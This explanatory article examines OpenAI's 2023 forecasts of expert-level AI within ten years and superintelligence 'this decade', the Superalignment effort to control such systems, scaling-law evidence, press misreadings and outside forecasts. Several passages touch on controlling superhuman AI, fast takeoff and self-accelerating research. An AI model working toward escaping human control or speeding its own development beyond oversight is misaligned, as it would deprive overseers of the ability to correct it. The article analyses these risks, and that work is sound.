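# OpenAI's 2023 forecast that superintelligence could arrive within a decade

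## What did OpenAI say in May and July 2023, and how strong were the claims?

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that artificial intelligence might overtake human experts in most fields within ten years. On 5 July the company wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive "this decade". It also announced a team called Superalignment that was to learn within four years how to control such a system, but dissolved it in May 2024, with more than three years left. The two statements set different thresholds and deadlines, so they are not a single forecast of superintelligence within a decade, and OpenAI gave no probability for either.

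OpenAI began in 2015 with the aim of building AI as capable as a person. By early 2023 it was a company controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on what its investors could earn, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published that February. When the first of the two statements appeared in May, ChatGPT was almost six months old, and GPT-4, the stronger model behind its paid version, had been out for two months. The previous week, Altman had testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the risks of AI.

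Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, all founders of the company, signed the May text, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thanked six others for their help, including Helen Toner, then a member of the nonprofit's board. The July text, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), came from Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, who were to co-lead the new team.

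### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is OpenAI's stated goal. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's February essay described AGI more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans", and treated the first AGI as one point on a continuum, with more capable systems probably following. He gave no dates and said that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still described AGI as the company's mission.

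The subtitle of OpenAI's May post described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", and in July Leike and Sutskever wrote of systems "much smarter than" humans. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* described it as a hypothetical model that is smarter than the most gifted person and excels in many areas instead of one. None of these descriptions gives a test that anyone could run. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a critical reading of the May post from the same week, argued that OpenAI defined superintelligence only by reference to AGI, which has no settled definition, so superintelligence has none either. The newsletter also found that the term had appeared twice on OpenAI's official blog in eight years, both times in 2023. TIME later recalled that OpenAI used to stress that its mission was AGI and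 not superintelligence, so the 2023 posts were a change in what the company talked about in public.

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. In comments to NIST, the US standards institute, OpenAI wrote that aligned systems "reliably do what humans intend them to do". Its main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which its researchers had described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3, an earlier language model, and trained it to imitate good answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward for training the first model further. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with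 slight differences in how it collected the data.

RLHF only works if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike and Sutskever argued in July that people could not do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so the method would fail at superintelligence. The date mattered to them because OpenAI would need a better technique by then. To find one, they asked for researchers and compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured by then.

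### The May sentence

The body of the May post opens with the ten-year statement. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, given "the picture as we see it now", it was "conceivable" that AI would, within ten years, "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as "one of today's largest corporations".

The forecast sets two conditions, one about skill and one about quantity of work, and both are loose. "Expert skill level" could mean the typical specialist or the best one in the world, and the gap between the two is large in most professions. OpenAI did not say whether "most domains" includes physical work such as surgery or plumbing. The comparison with a corporation is even harder to interpret, because the wording could refer to a single AI system or to all the AI systems in the world taken together. A single system that met this condition would be extraordinary,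 since it would do the work of several hundred thousand employees. The bar is much lower for all systems combined, and it isn't obvious that passing it would feel like a turning point.

The sentence also does not contain the word superintelligence, though the title, the subtitle and the next two paragraphs do, so a reader could easily assume that the ten years refer to it. The subtitle places superintelligence well beyond AGI, while exceeding experts in most domains sounds much like AGI, or a little above it. The Algorithmic Bridge called the ambiguity intentional at the time. It argued that an outsider could fairly take the deadline to be for superintelligence, that this would be too soon "even by optimists' standards", and that AGI by 2033 was the reasonable reading. Intent is hard to establish from a text of some 800 words, but that reading seems right. Taken literally, the founders said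 that something close to AGI was possible by May 2033, and they gave no date for superintelligence.

They also gave no argument for the ten-year timeframe. They used the forecast as the premise of a post about how governments and companies should oversee the most powerful AI systems, and went straight on to that subject.

### The July sentence

Six weeks later, in July, Leike and Sutskever made a claim with a higher threshold and an earlier date than the one in May. They wrote, "While superintelligence seems far off now, we believe it could arrive this decade." The threshold was explicitly superintelligence, and the deadline was the end of 2029, or the end of 2030 if decades are counted from year one. Reporters, including those at SiliconANGLE (2023) and Engadget, also took "this decade" to mean by the end of the decade.

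The July claim was therefore the stronger of the two. A superintelligence would exceed expert skill in most domains, so anyone who gave superintelligence a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would have to give the May statement's claim about expert skill at least a 20% chance by May 2033. But one could consistently think expert-level AI quite likely by 2033 and superintelligence very unlikely by 2030, a view that many people in 2023 would have called moderate.

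In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever explained that they used the word "superintelligence" rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". They were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so they chose to "aim for the more difficult target". A method that can control a superintelligent system should also work on a weaker one, but a method designed for weaker systems may fail on a superintelligent one. The July date is therefore partly a planning assumption. Leike and Sutskever claimed that superintelligence by 2030 was possible enough to prepare for, not that it was their best guess. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported the choice of the higher target, but most of the coverage did not mention it.

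The phrase "seems far off now" fits with this, and with Altman's public comments between the two posts. On 8 June, *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too crazy...* (Prakash, 2023) quoted him calling AI "wildly overhyped in the short term". That view is compatible with large expectations for 2030 or 2033.

In the July post, OpenAI also set a goal, separate from its forecast, of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years, by July 2027. It called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and said the company was "not guaranteed to succeed".

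| Statement | What would have to happen | Latest date | Hedge | Share of the period elapsed by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year statement, 22 May 2023 | AI exceeds expert skill in most domains and matches the output of a very large corporation | 22 May 2033 | "conceivable" | about 35% |
| Decade statement, 5 July 2023 | Superintelligence arrives | End of 2029 (or of 2030) | "could"; "seems far off now" | about 53% (or 46%) |
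| Four-year goal, 5 July 2023 | OpenAI solves the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment | 5 July 2027 | "not guaranteed to succeed" | about 85% |

### Why "conceivable" can hardly be scored

Scoring a forecast requires a deadline, a test of whether the event happened, and a probability. The May sentence gives a deadline. Its test is vague, as the problems with "most domains" and the corporation comparison show, though the answer may be obvious by 2033. The bigger problem is that the sentence gives no probability.

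Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose AI has not passed expert level in most domains by 22 May 2033. A forecaster who said 5% scores 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, while one who said 50% scores 0.25, a hundred times as high. If AI has passed that level, the forecaster who said 5% does worse, scoring 0.95 squared, or about 0.90, while the other still scores 0.25.

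People with very different estimates could honestly have written "conceivable" in 2023. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would not have used the word in a company statement, and someone who put it at 90% would presumably have written "likely". That leaves a range of perhaps 2% to 60%, though these limits are a guess about ordinary English. Judging in 2033 whether Altman, Brockman and Sutskever forecast well will require assigning them a probability, and the verdict will depend on the one chosen.

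The July sentence, "We believe it could arrive this decade," also fits a wide range of probabilities. OpenAI backed it with a pledge of a fifth of its compute, which shows that Leike and Sutskever did not think the probability negligible but doesn't narrow the range much further. They wrote in the same post that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and if one takes that seriously, a 5% chance of its arrival justifies the commitment about as well as a 50% chance does.

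The four-year goal isn't a prediction, but it is the easiest of the three to check because it has a date and a standard for success. In another footnote, OpenAI said a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

### How the press read the two posts

Little of this caution reached newspaper readers. The clearest change was in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, which said that AI systems "will" outperform experts in most fields in the next decade. It also put a paraphrase in quotation marks, as if the words were OpenAI's. OpenAI did use "will", but in a clause that depends on "it's conceivable that", and without those words the sentence becomes a flat prediction. BitPinas' *ChatGPT Developer Predicts “SuperIntelligent” AI Will Arrive This Decade* similarly changed the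 "could" in OpenAI's July sentence to "will" in its headline.

Most headlines kept "could" but misstated what could happen. Fox News' *AI could grow so powerful it replaces experienced professionals within 10 years* turned a claim about skill into one about jobs, though software can beat professionals at a task for years before anyone replaces them with it. Business Insider's *ChatGPT's makers say AI could surpass humanity within the next 10 years* widened "expert skill level in most domains" to humanity as a whole and tied it to superintelligence, though the article itself kept "conceivable". CBS News' headline, *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says*, was close to the original, but the article referred to "Altman's prediction", which implies a firmer view than he had stated.

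Two outlets treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although this reading of OpenAI's claims depends on the distinction. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* described AGI as "also known as superintelligence" and reported a warning that its arrival was unavoidable, but the founders had written that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) also treated the terms as synonyms, and so reported that the founders called superintelligence "achievable in the next ten years".

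After the July post, the errors went the other way and understated OpenAI's claim. Capelouto (2023), in *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*, changed "this decade" to "within the next decade", which adds three years or more. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, also gave ten years and lowered the threshold from superintelligence to "human-like machine intelligence", attributing something like the May forecast to the July announcement.

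OpenAI's title and opening sentence are partly to blame, and so is one of its critics. His piece in The Algorithmic Bridge ran under the line "OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare", and he admitted in the text that a concrete date makes the subject more attractive. The most careful record of OpenAI's sentence is O'Toole (2023), *Quote*, a message sent to the American Dialect Society's mailing list the morning after publication. O'Toole copied the sentence in full, with its date and authors, and added that its importance "can only be determined retrospectively".

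By the end of the year, OpenAI's wording had moved closer to the press's version. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which presented the Superalignment team's first paper on 14 December, Leike and his colleagues wrote that superintelligence "could be developed within the next ten years". OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which announced a $10 million research fund, used the phrase "could arrive within the next 10 years". Both statements combine the July post's threshold, superintelligence, with the ten-year span from May. This puts the latest date at December 2033, three or four years later than in the July post. The December claim is compatible with July's but weaker, since anything that could arrive by 2030 could also arrive by 2033. OpenAI gave no reason in either text for the longer span.

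## What did the dates rest on?

Neither post supports its date with an argument, a model or a trend. The ten-year statement begins with "the picture as we see it now", but the post does not describe that picture, and in July Leike and Sutskever stated only a belief. Readers have to piece together the basis for the dates from other things the same people wrote and said, mostly in the same year.

OpenAI later gave an argument for its dates in *AI progress and recommendations*. It wrote that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. It then gave years for what it expected next. Readers can dispute the trends or whether they support those years.

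The May post does contain one hint in its last paragraph, where Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained why stopping superintelligence would be so difficult. They wrote that the cost of building it falls every year, the number of groups trying is "rapidly increasing", and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". These reasons also imply that it will come sooner than it otherwise would, but they don't imply a date, because the founders gave neither the current cost nor how fast it was falling.

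### What Leike said about the pace

Leike gave two interviews soon after the July announcement. In one, with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, the host passed on a listener's question about whether Leike expected AGI in roughly four years. He answered that "nobody really knows", but that "a lot of us" expected systems to become much more capable over the next few years. He thought it very possible that AI could automate research in that time, but said it might not happen. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he said superintelligence might arrive before the four years were up, or there might still be no model good enough to help with alignment research.

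This is the only explanation of the pace that a co-author of the July post gave at any length, and it amounts to an expectation shared by colleagues. Those colleagues had an advantage over outsiders because they had worked with GPT-4 before its release, but their experience with it was discouraging. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the team had fine-tuned GPT-4 on alignment data and tried to use it to help with their research. He told AXRP that it was "just not very useful" because it wasn't smart enough, and he thought the same could happen with GPT-5. So the confidence about the next few years must have come from the trend, not from watching a model almost succeed at research.

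To explain the trend, Leike told 80,000 Hours that compute had played a major role in all the headline results of the previous ten years and that simple ideas often work very well when researchers scale them up. On AXRP he said that developers could get a model capable of alignment research by training a much larger one, and that "eventually it will just be smart enough". Neither interview comes closer than that to deriving the July date, and the explanation doesn't include a timeframe.

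### Scaling laws

Measurements, many of them by OpenAI, supported the belief that larger models become smarter. Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then measure its test loss on text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

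Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI. They found that the loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute), as long as the other two are not in short supply. Their formula for compute, when the developer divides it optimally, is:

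L(C) = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

Here C is in petaflop-days, each of which is about 86 billion billion arithmetic operations. With 1,000 petaflop-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.88, meaning the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 15%. With 10,000, the loss is 1.68 and the probability is about 19%. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5%, slightly more than doubling compute does.

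The returns are small but very regular. Kaplan and colleagues found that the relation held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. They saw no sign of it flattening at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much harder test of the approach. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve relating loss L to compute C, of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with far less compute than GPT-4. The constant c is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is never fully predictable. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to forecast its final loss without any partial results, and the forecast was close.

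A few months before the two posts, OpenAI had seen an extrapolation over at least three orders of magnitude succeed on its most important product. This success seems very likely to have been a large part of "the picture", but that is an inference, since neither post mentions it.

### The jump on exams

Most people outside the field care more about exam scores than about test loss. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 a range of exams designed for people, without training either model specifically for them. Some of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also ran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

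| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th | 163, about 88th |
| US biology olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 43 of 150, 31st to 33rd | 87 of 150, 99th to 100th |
| GRE, quantitative part (graduate admission) | 147 of 170, about 25th | 163 of 170, about 80th |
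| GRE, writing part | 4 of 6, about 54th | 4 of 6, about 54th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150, 10th to 19th | 30 of 150, 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 260, below 5th | 392, below 5th |

The bar exam result got the most attention, and the improvement had been fast. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found in December that an earlier GPT model could not yet pass the multiple-choice part, though there were signs that it was close. When its two best answers were counted instead of one, it beat the reported human average in five of seven subjects. Three months later GPT-4 passed the whole exam. Anyone at OpenAI who followed this could easily have concluded that ten more years would be enough for expert skill in most fields.

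That conclusion needs a lot of care, because the May statement compares AI with experts, while the percentiles mostly compare it with exam candidates. In May 2023, the month of the ten-year statement, Eric Martínez re-analysed GPT-4's bar exam result, its most famous advance. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that he put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 45th percentile of those who qualify as attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys. Writing is much of what lawyers do, so by this measure GPT-4 was well short of the typical lawyer.

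Even a fair percentile would not show how well the model does the job. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, argues that passing the bar exam once is weak evidence of performance on real legal problems. It adds that the score is harder to interpret because OpenAI had published nothing about how it built the training data. Still, it calls the result "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require the candidate to draft memos about complicated situations.

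GPT-4's uneven scores are a further problem for the forecast. It scored near the top in a biology olympiad and near the bottom in competitive programming, and on two of the exams in the table it did the same as or worse than GPT-3.5. The May statement refers to "most domains", so the date depends on how quickly the slowest of those domains improve, and a few spectacular results are weak evidence of that.

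### Why falling loss does not give a date

Forecasting from a scaling law when AI will reach a given ability requires knowing how much compute developers will use in a given year, what loss that compute will produce, and which skills a model with that loss will have. The scaling law predicts only the loss.

OpenAI probably knew a fair amount about the compute it would have over the next few years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the 20% pledge applied to all the compute the company had access to or had ordered, and a company can estimate the size of its next models quite well from its orders. This is a good basis for expectations about 2025 but a much weaker one for 2033, when compute will depend on investors, chip factories and power supplies that nobody could foresee in 2023.

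The reasoning fails at the step from loss to skill. Suppose the compute for the largest models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little more than threefold. After ten years it would have grown by a factor of 100,000, and the 2020 formula predicts a loss 44% lower than at the start. The formula doesn't cover skills, so nobody could say in 2023 whether a model with that loss would give better tax advice than a good tax adviser.

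OpenAI did try to forecast a skill directly, using HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The researchers sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and found that, within a group, the average logarithm of the pass rate also followed a power law in compute. They recorded their predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The prediction was very accurate for the group they reported in detail and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

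This is impressive, but the method could not predict when a model would first do something that all earlier models had failed at. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the researchers included only problems that every one of the smaller models had solved at least once in many attempts. They could therefore predict only how a weak skill would improve. Exceeding experts in most domains must include many things that no earlier model could do, and superintelligence consists almost entirely of such things.

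Some skills don't consistently improve or decline as models grow. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome, larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and Leike agreed on AXRP that it is very difficult to know in what order skills will appear as models grow.

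There is also no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), which studies this question, describes the reason as still unclear five years after Kaplan's paper. The pattern has held over eight orders of magnitude, so it deserves some trust for the next one or two, but without a theory there is no way to tell where it stops.

### AI that speeds up its own development

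Steady scaling might get AI to expert level by 2033. The July statement requires a system much smarter than people by about 2030, and it is hard to see how Leike and Sutskever could have thought that possible without expecting progress to accelerate. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February essay, had described such an acceleration. In it, Altman wrote that an AGI "capable enough to accelerate its own progress" could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. He expected the transition to move fast in its final stages, even if it started slowly. The acceleration would come from AI systems doing AI research and producing better systems, which would then do the research faster.

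Altman did not commit himself to predicting acceleration. In the same essay he wrote that current progress "could hit a wall", and that after the first AGI it might continue at the rate of the past decade for a long time. Of these three possibilities, only acceleration fits comfortably with the July date. OpenAI never connected the two texts, so any link between them is at most implied.

Leike came closer to making the connection. On AXRP he called a fast takeoff, a rapid move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, "reasonably likely". When the host asked how fast, he said he didn't know, but he pointed to systems that learned Go, Dota and StarCraft and improved a lot from week to week. The comparison is weak because a game has a winner, so a system can play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. Research rarely gives such a clear signal, and Leike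 said in the same interview that there is no ground truth for the alignment questions he most wanted AI to answer.

He also named factors that could slow progress. Large training runs take months, so a better method does not immediately produce a better model, and it is unclear how many easy gains in computing efficiency remain. He wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which would let people produce about 100 or 1,000 times as much. By the same calculation, automating half the tasks would only double the output, and automating 90% would multiply it by ten. So by his own arithmetic, the large acceleration comes only after AI does nearly all the tasks, and only if experiments don't become the bottleneck.

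OpenAI's later statements are less dramatic about this stage. TIME quoted Altman as expecting "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. If he is right, AGI would have to arrive well before 2030 for the July date to hold. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI did put a date on the start of the process. It believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research together with its staff.

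### Aschenbrenner's later case

The July post names one contributor besides its two authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a member of the Superalignment team. His *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024 when he no longer worked at OpenAI, is the fullest written argument for dates like OpenAI's by anyone connected with the 2023 posts. It may resemble what the team believed in July 2023, but it is his own argument, written a year later, and cannot show what Leike and Sutskever had in mind.

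Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used for leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less compute, added about another half, so what he called effective compute was growing by about one order of magnitude a year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high school student. In the four years after GPT-4, he expected effective compute to grow by about as much as it had between those two models, some three to six orders of magnitude, and he expected a similar improvement in ability. He argued that this would make it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Superintelligence would follow soon afterwards, as huge numbers of automated researchers made a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

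He called the third ingredient "unhobbling". Existing models had abilities they could not use well, because they lacked things like long-term memory, a computer to work on and time to think. Fixing this would make them much more useful without more compute.

The compute estimate is the firmest part of the sum because people can count chips and spending. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, and Leike had called it an open question how many improvements remain. Unhobbling has no unit, so Aschenbrenner could not add it to the total, but he needed it to get from a clever chatbot to an AI that could work as a colleague.

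There was good evidence that such changes matter. Leike told 80,000 Hours that people had preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of plain GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters. But OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after that kind of training. In June 2024 it was still uncertain whether memory, tools and more time to think would do more than make models more helpful.

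The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest step. A high school student who reached the top percentile in a biology olympiad would not usually rank in the bottom 5% of programmers, and there is no reason why the next few orders of magnitude should add as much ability as the last few. Aschenbrenner's reply was essentially that people had predicted for years that the trend would end and had kept being wrong. That is a reasonable argument for expecting large improvements, but it doesn't show that they will produce an AI that can do a researcher's job.

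Data could also run short. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when a developer enlarges the model without adding data. Their recipe called for only about 22 times as much text for a 100,000-fold increase in compute. DeepMind researchers revised the recipe in 2022, raising the figure to about 300 times, which is a problem if models have already been trained on most of the useful text on the internet. Training on the same text again is a poor substitute for new text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a version of the loss formula in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially.

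Aschenbrenner said that this objection made his forecast much more uncertain, but he answered that models learn inefficiently from text. A student reads a few pages of a mathematics textbook slowly, tries the exercises and learns from mistakes. AI companies were working on ways for models to do something similar with data that the models generate themselves. He thought that this would probably succeed and might speed up progress. He could not offer much public evidence, because the leading companies had largely stopped publishing such work.

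The other major objection applies *Caveat Lector*'s point about lawyers to the whole economy. Jobs involve months of context, vague instructions and other people, which exams made up of short, self-contained questions don't test. Aschenbrenner blamed much of this gap on AI systems' missing memory and tools, and predicted that companies would eventually be able to hire an AI system much as they hire a remote employee. His reply is coherent, but it makes the forecast depend on unhobbling, the part of his argument that he didn't quantify.

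Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to expect AGI this decade in particular. Spending on AI could not keep growing at the same speed for long, and the easiest improvements in chips and algorithms would run out, so he expected progress to slow sharply by the early 2030s. If AGI had not arrived by then, it might take much longer. For example, suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from 2023 to 2030 and by half of one a year after that. If expert-level AI needs five orders of magnitude more than GPT-4, it would arrive in 2028. If it needs ten, it would arrive in 2036, three years after the ten-year statement's deadline, and if it needs fifteen, in 2046. Nobody in 2023 could tell how much it would need.

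## Did other forecasters agree, and what did critics say?

OpenAI's evidence did not yield a date, so the best check available in 2023 was to compare its forecast with those made outside the company. Most of the several outside forecasters who had published by then thought human-level AI by 2033 was possible but less likely than not. This fits OpenAI's word "conceivable" well enough, but their forecasts offered little support for superintelligence by 2030. Some critics thought OpenAI's dates were far too early, while others believed them and wanted the company to stop.

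### What forecasters outside OpenAI expected

The largest survey came from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has been questioning AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from autumn 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year took part. The team asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 researchers, the 50% date was 2060. In the journal version, Grace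 and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases the concern that enthusiasts were overrepresented.

The date is much less reliable than the sample size suggests. The team also asked 774 respondents when machines could take over every occupation, and their average forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The 774 respondents had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Question format also affected the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents who named a year for a given probability reached 50% after 17 years, while those who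 named a probability for a given year reached it after 34.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. They worked alone and then in teams that had to write down their reasoning. For dates after 2030, the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts, because the outcomes could take decades to learn. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, notes that there is little evidence on whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also accurate about the distant future.

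Tournament participants forecast when a single AI system would be able to answer questions expertly in many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level, learn an old Atari game quickly, and reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which a person tries hard to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Participants also forecast when Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probability for 2030 as 1%. The five AI experts who answered gave 9%.

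These forecasts were already out of date when OpenAI published its own. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, the median forecast for a weak form of AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who signs up, was 2028. By mid-2023 it had moved to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the median for a stronger form was October 2031. A year earlier, the median for the stronger form had been mid-2057. Large language models had improved a lot in between, but a median that moves by about 25 years in one year is not a stable guide to when AGI will arrive. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, recorded similar dates ten days after GPT-4 came out and noted that they refer to when the public learns of such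 a system, which could be later than when it first exists.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2020 she gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. In 2022 she moved the 50% date to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One of her main reasons was that she no longer thought such software had to automate all of science. Automating most AI research would be enough, because progress would then speed up by itself. OpenAI's July forecast seems to depend on the same acceleration.

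Cotra's original estimate came from a model that anyone can rerun. It uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, then projects hardware prices, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' spending to find the year when someone could afford it. The tournament's organisers put the superforecasters' assumptions about those three trends into the model and got a median of about 2090, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Most of the gap between the two estimates came from different assumptions about how fast compute gets cheaper and how fast spending on the largest training runs grows. By the time the organisers published, both sides had already got the price of compute wrong, but Cotra was closer.

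Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, publicly shortened his forecast that spring. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, described him as having "serious second thoughts" about his life's work. Hinton had believed that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder), but on 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence" (reproduced in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*).

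| Who and when | What would have to happen | Sample | Early odds | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,714 | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 774 | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | One system meets four criteria, including a two-hour Turing test | 32 to 34 | 5% by 2035 | 2060 |
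| Experts in the same tournament | The same | 23 to 24 | 5% by 2029 | 2046 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2023 | Weak AGI: one system with the skills of a typical college graduate | 747 | – | January 2026 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2023 | Stronger AGI, including a two-hour Turing test and robotic skills | Metaculus community | – | October 2031 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | One person | 15% by 2030 | About 2040 |
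| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people | One person | – | Range of 2028 to 2043 |

### How the forecasts compare with OpenAI's

The even-odds dates in the table run from 2026 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differing definitions. A system could meet the weak Metaculus test, which includes the math section of a college admission exam and all 24 rooms of a video game, and still be bad at most jobs. The stronger test includes being able to assemble a car. Cotra's threshold is based on AI's effects on the world, so AI could pass it just by making people far more productive. The AI Impacts definition is the strictest because it leaves out only aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, whereas OpenAI wrote "most domains".

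Superforecasters gave incompatible answers when the wording changed. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that by 2050 Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In a survey afterwards, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. More people answered the survey than the tournament question, which may explain part of the difference. But a later deadline should not lower the probability, so they must have pictured something harder in the survey.

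Medians are also hard to compare with OpenAI's statement. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. OpenAI's word "conceivable" implies only that the chance by 2033 is worth taking seriously. Someone whose median is 2047 can therefore fully agree with the May statement, so the figure to compare is the chance each forecaster gave of the event happening by 2033.

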